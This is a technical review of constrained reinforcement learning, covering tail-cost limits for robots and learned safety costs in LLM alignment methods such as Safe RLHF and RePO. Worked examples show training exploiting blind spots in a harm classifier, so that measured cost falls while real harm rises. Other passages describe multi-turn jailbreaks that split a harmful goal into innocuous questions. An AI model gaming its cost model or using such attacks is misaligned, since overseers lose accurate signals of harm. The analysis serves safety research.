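The normal distribution fits rare, large costs poorly. In the example of 90 low-cost and 10 high-cost episodes, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so the formula gives 10 + 1.75 × 30, or about 63, while the true figure is 100. A policy that costs 39 in a tenth of its episodes and nothing otherwise would pass a limit of 25 on this estimate.

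In their 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues therefore added a second version, whose critic learns the quantiles of future cost directly and averages the highest ones. They compared the two versions in a toy game where some spies retire after 5 missions and others complete 100, so the distribution of total cost has two peaks. The version using the normal approximation exceeded the limit when α was small, while the quantile version stayed within it at every α they tried. On the goal-reaching task, the limit on average cost over the worst half of episodes was 25. The normal version ended at 38.3 and the quantile version at 22.6, but the quantile version earned less than half as much reward.

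The normal version's λ had quickly settled at a low value on that task, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the critic wrongly rated an unsafe policy as safe. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes a general weakness of WCSAC in which the penalty stays too small if the critic underestimates the tail early in training. Tetteh and Fleming explain that the newer method instead adjusts λ by the measured tail of complete episodes, the tail version of the hybrid described earlier.

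A critic that overestimates tail costs causes a different problem, because a cautious agent may never try the action that would correct the estimate. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small maze with a cost limit of 5. A short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and a long path always has a cost of 4. With a 15 per cent chance of a guard, the short path's average cost is 4.7, which meets the limit on average but not over the worst 5 per cent of episodes. SAC-Lagrangian took the short path in all ten training runs. WCSAC found the long path in only six, and in the other four it typically took neither path.

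Their method, ORAC, trains several critics and uses the disagreement between them to guide exploration. While collecting data, it adds the disagreement to the reward estimate and subtracts it from the cost estimate, which shifts each action towards ones that might earn a high reward at a low tail cost. The finished policy does not use this shift. ORAC found the long path in all ten runs. When the chance of a guard was 10 per cent, ORAC found the path in eight runs and WCSAC found it in three.

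### The tail from a state and the tail of an episode

Even a perfect critic of this kind would leave a mismatch, because it estimates the tail of discounted cost from the present state onwards, while the agent is judged on the tail of undiscounted cost over whole episodes. Yang and colleagues convert the episode limit with the usual rescaling formula, which assumes evenly spread costs. They acknowledge that this assumption isn't strictly correct, but expect the error to be small because the constraint applies to states from all parts of the episode, as in CVPO.

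Averaging adds to the difference caused by discounting. WCSAC adjusts λ using the average of Γ over stored states, which can hide the worst episodes. Suppose a tenth of all layouts are so crowded that the robot can't avoid a cost of 100, while the rest have no hazards. The robot sees the layout at the start, so its future cost is certain. Ignoring discounting, Γ is 100 at the start of a crowded episode and 0 at the start of any other. The average is 10, so λ falls even though the worst tenth of episodes each have a cost of 100.

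This error can only make the constraint looser. The CVaR across all episodes uses one threshold η for every layout, whereas a critic in effect uses the best threshold for each layout. The average of the separate minimums can't exceed the joint minimum, so a limit on the average Γ at the start of an episode is never stricter than the same limit on the episode tail, and it is looser when the layouts differ in risk. This matters in practice because Safety Gym's layouts change. Yang and colleagues argue that a stored state can stand in for a starting state when discounting is strong or episodes are long, and they report that the substitution also works well in practice in other cases.

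An extra unit of cost raises the worst-tenth average only in episodes in the worst tenth, where it counts ten times as much as in the mean. The right action therefore also depends on the cost so far, as it does with a whole-episode budget, but the critic does not take that cost into account. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes that the best policy for the tail of a whole run may need to depend on the run's history.

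Dynamic, or nested, CVaR applies the tail measure afresh at every step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes it as assuming that the worst fraction of outcomes happens each time. It can be computed recursively, but it can be far too pessimistic about the whole episode. Suppose a robot takes 10 steps, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of costing 10. The mean cost per episode is 10 and the worst tenth of episodes average about 28, but the nested measure at α = 0.1 is 100, because it counts the bad outcome at every step. Lim and Malik, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, show that the usual practice of choosing actions by the CVaR from each state can produce a policy that is optimal for neither the nested CVaR nor the CVaR of the whole episode.

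The exact solution is to add the running total to the state, much as Sauté RL does with the remaining budget. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, do this for the tail of discounted reward. Translated to undiscounted cost, with y as the total so far, the agent pays at each step

max(0, y + c − η) − max(0, y − η).

The penalty at each step is zero until the running total of cost passes η, and equals the full cost after that. Over an episode the penalties add up to max(0, C − η), the quantity that the CVaR formula averages. An older version applied the whole penalty at the end, so the agent got no feedback during the episode. Muni and colleagues prove that their recursion has a single bounded solution, and one training run covers every value of α. But they approximate the running total with a grid of values, and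 the agent has to learn what to do at each combination of state and total.

### Limits on the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, control the tail through the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the episode cost. They want the cost to exceed a limit ℓ in at most a fraction ε of episodes. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance and states that

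P(C ≥ μ + x) ≤ σ²/(σ² + x²) for x > 0.

Setting x = ℓ − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives the constraint

μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ.

At ε = 0.1, this score is the mean cost plus three standard deviations. The policy with 90 low-cost and 10 high-cost episodes scores 10 + 3 × 30 = 100, exactly its CVaR, and the policy that always costs 10 scores 10. Limiting the score is conservative, since any policy that meets the limit also meets the same limit on CVaR and on the quantile. It can be needlessly strict for ordinary distributions. If the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, the score is about 27, which violates a limit of 25 even though no episode can cost more than 20.

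To learn the variance, their method, Canary, keeps the cost so far, y, in the state. Without discounting, a step of cost c raises the squared total by

(y + c)² − y² = c² + 2yc.

The first unit of cost in an episode adds 1 to the squared total, and the eleventh adds 21. The squared total is the sum of these additions, so CPO can handle it. Canary did not discount cost in the experiments, so its constraint applies to the same episode totals that the judge counts.

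The main advantage is lower noise. With 100 episodes and ε = 0.02, a CVaR estimate uses only the two worst episodes, while the mean and variance use all 100. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of a CVaR estimate grows in proportion to 1/ε as ε shrinks. For their constraint, the relative variance depends on the share of episodes with any cost at all, so the advantage disappears where cost is rare.

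The experiments used a walking robot with a limited battery, a goal-reaching robot and a small frozen lake with slippery tiles. Each task allowed the cost to exceed its limit in at most 2 per cent of episodes. The table gives the share of 30 training runs that met this requirement on average over the second half of training, followed by the reward. CVaR-CPO uses a quantile critic to limit CVaR, and the version of CPO tested assigns a cost of 1 to each episode that exceeds the limit.

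| Task | Canary | CVaR-CPO | CPO | Reward without constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-powered walker | 100%; 81 | 0%; 123 | 0%; 203 | 1,321 |
| Goal-reaching robot | 87%; 4.0 | 87%; 6.4 | 0%; 12.1 | 69.0 |
| Frozen lake | 87%; 0.67 | 53%; 0.93 | 7%; 0.96 | 1.0 |

Canary was the most reliable overall, but it earned less reward than the other two methods on every task. On the walker, its cost exceeded the limit in 0.2 per cent of episodes, a tenth of what the requirement allowed. On the first two tasks, none of its runs satisfied the Cantelli constraint they were trained on, but they mostly met the limit they were judged by, because the training constraint was much stricter.

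The same experiments show that high costs can be far more common than a normal distribution implies. For the walker, the limit was typically about six standard deviations above the mean, which under a normal distribution implies a violation in roughly one episode in a billion. The real rate was about two million times higher.

### Where training controlled the tail

Tetteh and Fleming found a tail of high-cost episodes under standard algorithms and tried to remove it with four families of stricter methods. The first pursued reward only in states where a reachability critic predicted a safe future. The second showed the agent its remaining budget, as in Sauté RL. The third updated λ using the tail of measured episode costs, and the fourth combined this with a quantile critic. They kept 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1.

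No measured policy met the limit. As the penalties increased on PointGoal1, reward fell towards zero, while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the worst-tenth cost stayed between 200 and 420, and the policies also earned almost no reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so any penalty that deters harm also deters progress.

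That can't be the whole explanation. The obstacles in PointGoal1 don't move, so a robot that parked on safe ground would have no further cost. The methods failed to find even this safe but useless policy, which suggests that training failed. Noise may have contributed, because the third family computed the tail from the ten latest episodes, so the "worst tenth" was a single episode.

The results were much better on locomotion tasks, where simulated robots run under a speed limit. OQ-SAC combines a quantile critic with exploration adapted from ORAC and keeps λ fixed for each task. The next table gives reward, mean cost and worst-tenth cost.

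| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2,868; 0; 0 | 3,255; 308; 597 |
| Hopper | 877; 0.1; 1.0 | 1,164; 70; 97 |
| Ant | 2,656; 0.9; 0.9 | 2,909; 2.9; 6.1 |
| Walker | 1,617; 2.4; 10.7 | 1,273; 1.6; 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6; 58; 358 | −0.2; 55; 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2; 99; 397 | −2.6; 45; 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7; 88; 468 | −0.3; 49; 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1; 20; 204 | 0.0; 8; 76 |

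OQ-SAC met the tail limit in every run on three of the four locomotion tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth, the walker. On the half-cheetah and the hopper, a version that penalised average cost instead of tail cost was also safe in every run, and so was a version without the special exploration.

Ordinary mean constraints also worked in some cases when their budgets were lower. With a training budget of 10 instead of 25, SAC-Lagrangian had no cost in its worst tenth of episodes on the half-cheetah and a reward of 1,693. With a budget of 5, it had no cost in its worst tenth on the hopper and a reward of 1,000. PPO-Lagrangian also became safe on the hopper, but it stayed unsafe on the half-cheetah at every budget tested. These budgets are above 2.5, so they don't guarantee a safe tail, and each result comes from a single training run. Still, lowering the budget on the mean is an easy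 first thing to try.

Locomotion may be easier because the cost depends mainly on the robot's own speed. A robot that has learned to run slightly below the limit can do so in nearly every episode, which keeps both the average cost and the cost of the worst episodes low. The half-cheetah policy that Tetteh and Fleming examined stayed within the budget in all 200 test episodes, with a typical reward of about 2,900. On PointButton1, only 7 per cent of episodes were safe.

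At least one method controlled the tail on each of the four locomotion tasks, and none did on any navigation task. The two groups of tasks differ in many ways, so the study can't establish that the type of task causes the difference. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run each. With one, four and eight hazards, the worst-tenth cost was 41, 82 and 177, while reward barely changed. But with two hazards, the robot earned no reward and had a worst-tenth cost of 116, even though 94 per cent of its episodes were within the budget. Most of the study's other results rest on three training runs, and each run's tail estimate is based on ten episodes.

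Other experiments suggest that tail costs in navigation tasks can be controlled. McCarthy and colleagues used modified versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with 400 steps and a cost limit of 10, the same 0.025 per step. On PointGoal1, ORAC with the limit applied to the worst half of episodes had an average cost of 8.9 in that half and earned a reward of 34.2. SAC-Lagrangian had a worst-half cost of 25.4 and a reward of 35.1. McCarthy and colleagues trained for five million steps, five times as many as Tetteh and Fleming, and averaged over a larger share of episodes, so the results are hard to compare directly. But longer training is an obvious thing to test before concluding that a tail can't be controlled.

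### When the average is enough

For harm that adds up across episodes, the average may be all that matters. If a fleet of robots completes 1,000 episodes, the policy with a constant cost of 10 causes 10,000 units of wear. The erratic policy causes the same amount on average, and its total typically varies by only about 9 per cent. An owner who pays for parts or electricity has little reason to prefer either policy, and a tail constraint would only rule out useful ones. This changes if a single episode can use up a resource, because energy saved on other days doesn't help a robot whose battery dies halfway home.

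The mean is also easier to train on. It fits the Bellman recursion without a running total, and every episode contributes to the estimate. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that the gradients of sampled CVaR can get noisier as the tail fraction shrinks. It keeps the constraint on mean cost and adds a penalty where its critics' estimates differ. Tail constraints can also reduce reward. In WCSAC's original tests, on a task with one fixed hazard and a cost limit of 15, the version that limited cost in the worst tenth of episodes brought that cost to 14.3, but its reward was −0.43, compared with 0.97 without a constraint.

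In the same tests, SAC-Lagrangian met the limit with a mean cost of 14.3, while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 141.8. If cost represents injuries, the many safe episodes don't help the people hurt in the others. Muni and colleagues give the example of a treatment plan that improves the average outcome but harms a minority of patients. Averaging a language model's harm over prompts raises a similar concern. In such cases it is better to limit the tail, even if that lowers reward somewhat.

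The designer still has to choose which cost to measure in the tail. McCarthy and colleagues also trained agents to heat and cool a building through occasional power cuts, and the cost counted temperature errors over a whole month. WCSAC cut the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of months from 861 to 700, within the limit of 720. But during the power cuts, it left 66 per cent of energy demand unmet, compared with 61 per cent for SAC-Lagrangian. Most of a month's cost can come from ordinary hours, so an agent can improve its worst months without handling power cuts any better.

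The choice of α matters too. If a policy is unsafe at all 1,000 steps of one episode in a thousand and safe in every other episode, its average cost over the worst tenth of episodes is only 10. If one such episode would be a disaster, the designer needs a much smaller α or a direct limit on the probability of failure.

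## Learned safety costs and limits averaged over prompts

Most of the mismatches described so far come from adding up the same costs in different ways. Training can also penalize the wrong thing when it uses a stand-in cost, which is a shaped or learned signal that replaces the harm the agent is judged on. Engineers need these signals because a robot gets no feedback about a collision until it happens, and because nobody can write a formula for whether a language model's answer is harmful.

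### Costs that warn before harm occurs

The practical version of CPO adds a warning signal to the true cost as a safety margin. *Constrained Policy Optimization* defines the training cost of a step as

c⁺ = c + Δ,

where c is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and Δ is the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The prediction comes from a model that the program updates in every round. Suppose a robot approaches a hazard for ten steps, with Δ at 0.4 in each, and then spends five steps inside it. Ignoring any padding inside the hazard, the true cost is 5 and the training cost is 9. With a budget of 25, the robot can cross about 2.8 times per episode on average, for a true cost of about 14. The padding also gives the robot feedback before it reaches the hazard, which makes a sparse cost easier to learn from.

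Because Δ is never negative, the padded cost is at least as high as the true cost even if the predictions are useless, so bad predictions can reduce reward but can't loosen the constraint. In a comparison that counted only the true cost, padding almost offset the approximation errors that CPO's violation bound allows for, although CPO nearly met the limit without padding.

When a warning signal replaces the true cost, the agent receives no penalty for harm that the signal misses. If engineers penalize a robot only for approaching people at high speed, it receives no penalty for slowly trapping someone against a wall.

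### How errors in the stand-in become violations

Let c be the true cost of a step and ĉ the stand-in cost. Adding and subtracting ĉ at every step of an episode gives

true cost of π = stand-in cost of π + E[Σ (c − ĉ)]
≤ stand-in cost of π + E[Σ max(0, c − ĉ)],

where both averages are over the states and actions that policy π visits. The second line ignores the steps where the stand-in charges too much. If training holds the stand-in cost to 25 and the stand-in is too low by 0.01 per step on average, the true cost of a 1,000-step episode can reach 35. CPO's padding makes the last term zero.

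Developers usually measure the error of a learned cost on a test set, but the inequality depends on its error on what the trained policy does. Optimisation widens the gap between these two errors. Suppose a language model can refuse a dangerous request, for a reward of 1, or give any of 100 harmful answers, each with a reward of 3. A classifier gives 99 of the harmful answers a cost of 1 but gives the last a cost of 0, so its error rate on them is 1 per cent. At λ = 5, a recognised harmful answer nets 3 − 5 = −2, a refusal nets 1 and the missed answer nets 3. The best policy gives the missed answer every time. A higher λ doesn't help, because the classifier assigns no cost to either the missed answer or the refusal.

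Developers normally restrain this by subtracting β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and a reference model. The best policy then gives answer y with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp((r − λĉ)/β),

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving that answer. Suppose the reference model refuses half of the time and otherwise picks a harmful answer at random. The table keeps λ at 5 and shows what happens as β falls and training has more freedom.

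| β | Harmful answers according to the stand-in | Harmful answers in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| 1 | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 99.5% |

Moderate training lowers both the stand-in cost and the real harm. With further training, the stand-in cost keeps falling but the real harm rises, so developers who track only the stand-in cost see what looks like steady progress.

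### Safe RLHF

Language models are the main case of learned safety costs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward that a second model has learned from human comparisons of answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a separate cost model and a constraint. Each episode is one prompt and one answer, so costs that come hundreds of decisions later matter little here.

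1. Crowdworkers label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also compare answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels.
3. The language model learns to maximise the reward subject to a limit on the average cost, with the usual adjustable multiplier λ.

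For a pair in which answer y₁ is more harmful than y₂, the cost model C minimises

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a score into a probability, and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term, known as the Bradley–Terry loss, rewards the right ranking. The other two push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so these scores can be negative, unlike the costs considered so far.

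Dai and colleagues first state their goal as a cost of at most zero for every possible answer. They then replace it with a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee the safety of every answer. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives much the same reason for doing so.

After three rounds of the method, the share of answers to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent for Alpaca-7B, a small and now dated model. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. These human judgments make the result more credible than the cost model's scores alone would. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.83 per cent of test answers correctly, and a classifier that is wrong about one answer in seven can't establish a harm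 rate of 2.45 per cent. The human labels are also noisy, since crowdworkers agreed with each other on harmlessness in only about two thirds of cases.

### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

When costs can be negative, safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average. If nine prompts have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +5, the average is (−9 + 5)/10 = −0.4, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is harmful. Non-negative costs would prevent this.

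Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". The limit allows more harmful answers as the safe answers become safer. If safe answers score −a and harmful ones score +5, a limit of zero on the average score allows a harmful share of a/(a + 5), which is 17 per cent at a = 1, 29 per cent at a = 2 and 71 per cent at a = 12. A model can therefore give more harmful answers and stay within the limit by refusing other requests more sternly. A stricter limit of −0.9 reduces the permitted share to 1.7 per cent at a = 1, but only to 16 per cent at a = 2.

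Peng and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a model whose average safety cost was already within the limit, even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not reduce the number of unsafe answers, but training with a limit on each answer did.

### Charging only positive costs

The RePO method replaces the cost C with max(0, C), a step called rectification. In the ten-prompt example, the average rectified cost is 5/10 = 0.5, so the model violates a limit of zero. The average can reach zero only if no answer has a positive cost.

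In each round, the program uses the cost model to divide the sampled answers into safe and unsafe ones. It optimizes only reward on the safe answers, and uses the combined advantage (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ) on the unsafe ones. The penalty weight λ rises in proportion to the average rectified cost, up to a limit, and never falls.

That bound can keep λ too low to deter mildly harmful answers. Suppose a harmful answer earns 3 more units of reward than a refusal. To deter it, λ must exceed 0.6 if the answer's cost is 5, but 30 if its cost is 0.1.

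Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024). SACPO trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other and, like Safe RLHF, limits the average cost over prompts. The next table gives the average cost and the share of safe answers according to the cost model, then the share of safe answers according to GPT-4.

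| Model | Method | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
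| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's average cost on Alpaca-7B was far below zero, yet a cost model of the kind it uses rated 9.4 per cent of its answers unsafe. Both judges rated RePO the safest method on both models. The reward model used in RePO's training also scored its answers as slightly more helpful than those of the starting models.

The two shares of safe answers in each row are not directly comparable, because GPT-4 judged a largely different set of prompts. The changes from the starting model are more informative. On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF cut the share of unsafe answers sixfold according to the cost model, but only from 76 to 49 per cent according to GPT-4. RePO cut it fourteenfold according to the cost model and from 76 to 28 per cent according to GPT-4. Training would produce this pattern if it exploited errors in the cost model, although harder prompts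 could also produce it. Rectification stops safe answers from offsetting harmful ones, but it can't penalise harm that the cost model fails to detect.

### High-confidence limits

A measured average may also be within the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training it requires

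average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit and K is a safety factor that shrinks as the samples get larger. The program then scores the finished model's answers to m held-out prompts. With a limit of zero, it releases the model only if

average cost + t × (standard deviation)/√m ≤ 0,

and otherwise returns no model. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution. For an allowed failure probability of 10 per cent and a large m, it is about 1.28. Suppose the average is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 5. With 4,000 held-out prompts the margin is 0.10 and the model passes, but with 100 prompts the margin is 0.65 and it fails.

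In 30 trials with an allowed failure probability of 10 per cent, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the real failure rate were 10 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials would be only 4 per cent, so the result supports the guarantee. But every candidate passed the held-out test, so the trials don't show how well that test catches unsafe models. In a separate experiment with one trial per limit, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

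"Unsafe" in these trials means that the average score is over the limit, so the high confidence applies only to the average. A model that scores −1 on 90% of its answers and +5 on the other 10% has an average of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.8. With 4,000 held-out prompts, the upper bound on its average is −0.36, so it passes the test comfortably even though 400 of its answers are harmful.

A score of zero also means less here than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons. The training loss doesn't change if all the scores for a prompt shift by the same amount, so it doesn't tie zero to the boundary between safe and harmful answers. There is some independent evidence from GPT-4, which rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful on 46 of 100 test prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29.

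RAD, a later method from *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), constrains the distribution of costs, not only their average. It ranks the costs of the trained model's answers from lowest to highest, does the same for a reference model, and compares the costs at each rank. The constraint requires the improvements to add up to at least 10 on average. Weights can make the highest costs count more, and one choice of weights gives CVaR.

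The unweighted constraint is looser than this description suggests, because it averages improvements without subtracting deterioration. If training lowers the cost by 12 at the first nine tenths of the ranks and raises it by 20 at the last tenth, the improvements average 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. The model meets the constraint even though its worst answers have become worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the deterioration vanishes, which they expect to happen through training in practice. CVaR weights rule out this particular trade-off because they count only the worst answers.

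### Errors of the cost models

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) compared Safe RLHF's cost model with human experts on 1,000 prompts. The cost model accepted 94 of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, and the experts judged 86 of those safe. The experts also confirmed as safe 714 of the 786 answers that a rival classifier had accepted. Safe RLHF's cost model therefore recognised at most 12 per cent of the safe answers. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to keywords. For example, the cost model rated as unsafe a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

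Rejecting safe answers makes an agent less helpful but doesn't loosen the safety constraint. Accepting harmful answers does loosen it, and the two models were about equal in this respect. Of the answers each model accepted as safe, 8 out of 94 were harmful for Safe RLHF's cost model and 72 out of 786 for the new classifier, which recognised far more of the safe answers. The low acceptance rate of Safe RLHF's cost model is also hard to reconcile with the results of Peng and colleagues, whose cost model came from the same project and accepted 91 per cent of Safe RLHF's answers. The prompts were different, but the two teams may also have applied the cost models differently.

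Pandit and colleagues trained their classifier on 2,500 answers, each labeled safe or unsafe, instead of on comparisons between answers. They argue that comparisons can push a safe answer's score above zero just because other answers are safer. Five answers to one prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels, so the comparisons would outweigh the labels.

This objection doesn't apply to the loss that Dai and colleagues published. That loss adds a label term for each of the two answers in every comparison, so label terms outnumber comparison terms two to one, however many answers there are. Suppose all the answers are safe and the highest score is above zero. Each comparison term pushes that score up with a gradient of at most one half, while the label term for the same answer pushes it down with a gradient of more than one half. The score therefore falls below zero if the model can adjust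 each score freely. A real network shares parameters between answers, so it can still get individual scores wrong.

There is also evidence against relying on labels alone. Dai and colleagues found that using a plain safety classifier's output as the cost improved harmlessness much less than using their combined cost model. Pandit and colleagues changed the training data and the penalty as well as the cost model, so the two results don't show which kind of label is better.

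The CS-RLHF training method uses the penalty λ × max(0, average cost − d), where d is the limit. This resembles RePO's penalty but applies the max to the average cost instead of to each answer's cost. The classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much a safe answer can lower the average, but safe answers can still offset a harmful one. For example, nine answers scoring 0.05 and one scoring 0.95 average 0.14, which would meet a limit of 0.2.

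### Ordinary and adversarial prompts

A limit on average harm over the training prompts can still allow frequent harm on a rare kind of prompt. If at most 1 per cent of all answers may be harmful and attacks make up 2 per cent of the prompts, half of the attacks can succeed. If attacks become more common once the model is in use, the average rises even though the model hasn't changed. HC-RLHF's guarantee also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same.

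Pandit and colleagues found that on 500 ordinary prompts, most answers from both Safe RLHF and CS-RLHF had low cost and high reward. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, 98 of Safe RLHF's answers and 14 of CS-RLHF's were unsafe. This difference probably overstates CS-RLHF's advantage, because the cost model that scored the answers had also been used to train CS-RLHF and had learned from jailbreak examples. People who compared answers to 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, judged CS-RLHF's answer less harmful in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455.

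The tests of RAD used a separate judge for adversarial prompts. On ordinary prompts from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of human safety judgements, the cost model rated 93 per cent of Safe RLHF's answers safe and 97 per cent of those from RAD's CVaR version. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini chose the CVaR version in 28.6 per cent of cases and Safe RLHF in 24.9 per cent, with ties in the rest. These shares varied by about 7 percentage points between training runs, so the CVaR version's lead could easily be noise.

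| RAD version | Safe on ordinary prompts | Wins against Safe RLHF on HarmBench | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

With the exponential weights, which emphasise high costs without ignoring the rest, RAD kept a clearer lead. The Wang weights also emphasise high costs and did equally well on ordinary prompts, but their advantage disappeared on the attacks. A better score on ordinary prompts therefore doesn't reliably indicate robustness. GPT-4o-mini only compared pairs of answers, so the results don't show how many answers were harmful.

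### Single responses and whole conversations

Dai and colleagues trained on single exchanges and suggest extending the work to conversations in future. Small risks add up over the responses in a conversation as they do over a robot's steps. If each response has an independent 2 per cent chance of being harmful, about 18 per cent of ten-response conversations will contain at least one harmful response.

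This arithmetic assumes that a conversation is harmful only if one of its responses is. But a user might ask ten chemistry questions whose answers are harmless individually but together explain how to make a poison. A cost model that scores each response separately would assign these answers no cost, and a stricter threshold wouldn't help unless it also blocked ordinary chemistry. The cost model needs the conversation so far as input, just as a robot with a budget for the whole episode needs to track how much it has used.

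*MultiBreak* (2026) tested attacks on models that pursued the same harmful goals in a single prompt and in longer conversations. The conversations succeeded more often, and their success rate rose with the number of turns. *ShallowDefend* (2026) explains that such attacks need not contain any openly harmful request, so filters that check one message at a time offer little protection.

Part of the increase may come from the variety of the attacks rather than from the conversation itself. *TRACE* (2026) cites evidence that varying a single-prompt attack recovers much of the advantage of a multi-turn one. *MultiBreak* also used a different attack generator for the single prompts, so its comparison does not isolate the number of turns. A direct test of the mismatch would compare a model trained on single responses with an otherwise identical one trained on conversations, which *MultiBreak* does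 not do.

The same problem arises when a language model carries out tasks. Suppose an agent reads a file of passwords and, twenty steps later, uploads its working folder to a public website. Both actions can be routine, so a cost model that scores them separately may accept both, even though the judge would count the result as a password leak. Training on the task-level constraint requires a cost that depends on the history, or at least a record in the state that the agent has handled secret data.

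### When a stand-in is unavoidable

An imperfect stand-in can make an agent safer than the true cost would, as CPO's padding did, when the true harm is rare, delayed or hard to measure. If an accident happens once in 10,000 episodes, 1,000 training episodes have only about a 10 per cent chance of containing one, and the episodes without an accident give the agent nothing to learn from. Harm from a language model's answer may appear months later, or the developer may never hear of it, and asking people to judge every answer during training is too slow and expensive. How far developers can trust the stand-in depends on its error under the trained policy, which researchers have tried to reduce or detect in several ways.

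One remedy is to keep collecting labels. In each round of Safe RLHF, crowdworkers labelled answers from the model then in training, and from the second round researchers added prompts that had drawn unsafe answers from it. The new labels cover what the current policy does, so they target the error that matters in the inequality. The cost model's accuracy at separating safe from unsafe answers fell from 96 per cent in the first round to 85 per cent in the second, perhaps because the remaining mistakes were harder to recognise. Harmful answers fell to 2.45 per cent, which is encouraging, but Dai and colleagues did not run three rounds with only the original labels for comparison, so the benefit of the new labels is uncertain.

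Another safeguard is to estimate costs pessimistically, which researchers have mostly tried on simulated control tasks. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains several cost critics and uses the highest estimate. If three critics predict future costs of 18, 22 and 27 and the agent has 25 units left in its budget, the shield treats the action as unsafe, although the average prediction is within the budget. The paper describes this as a heuristic, and it fails if all the critics underestimate the same costs. On a half-cheetah task, where prediction errors were largest, the shield made the agent more conservative.

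*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds a penalty for uncertainty to the modelled cost and proves that the result is an upper bound on the expected true cost. When the cost so far plus this bound exceeds the budget, a known safe policy takes over. For learning from recorded data, *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the estimated cost of actions that are unsafe or unlike those in the data. These methods address uncertainty about which costs will follow an action. The cost model used for a language model can also misjudge whether an answer is harmful. HC-RLHF's margin doesn't cover that error, because it accounts only for the limited number of samples.

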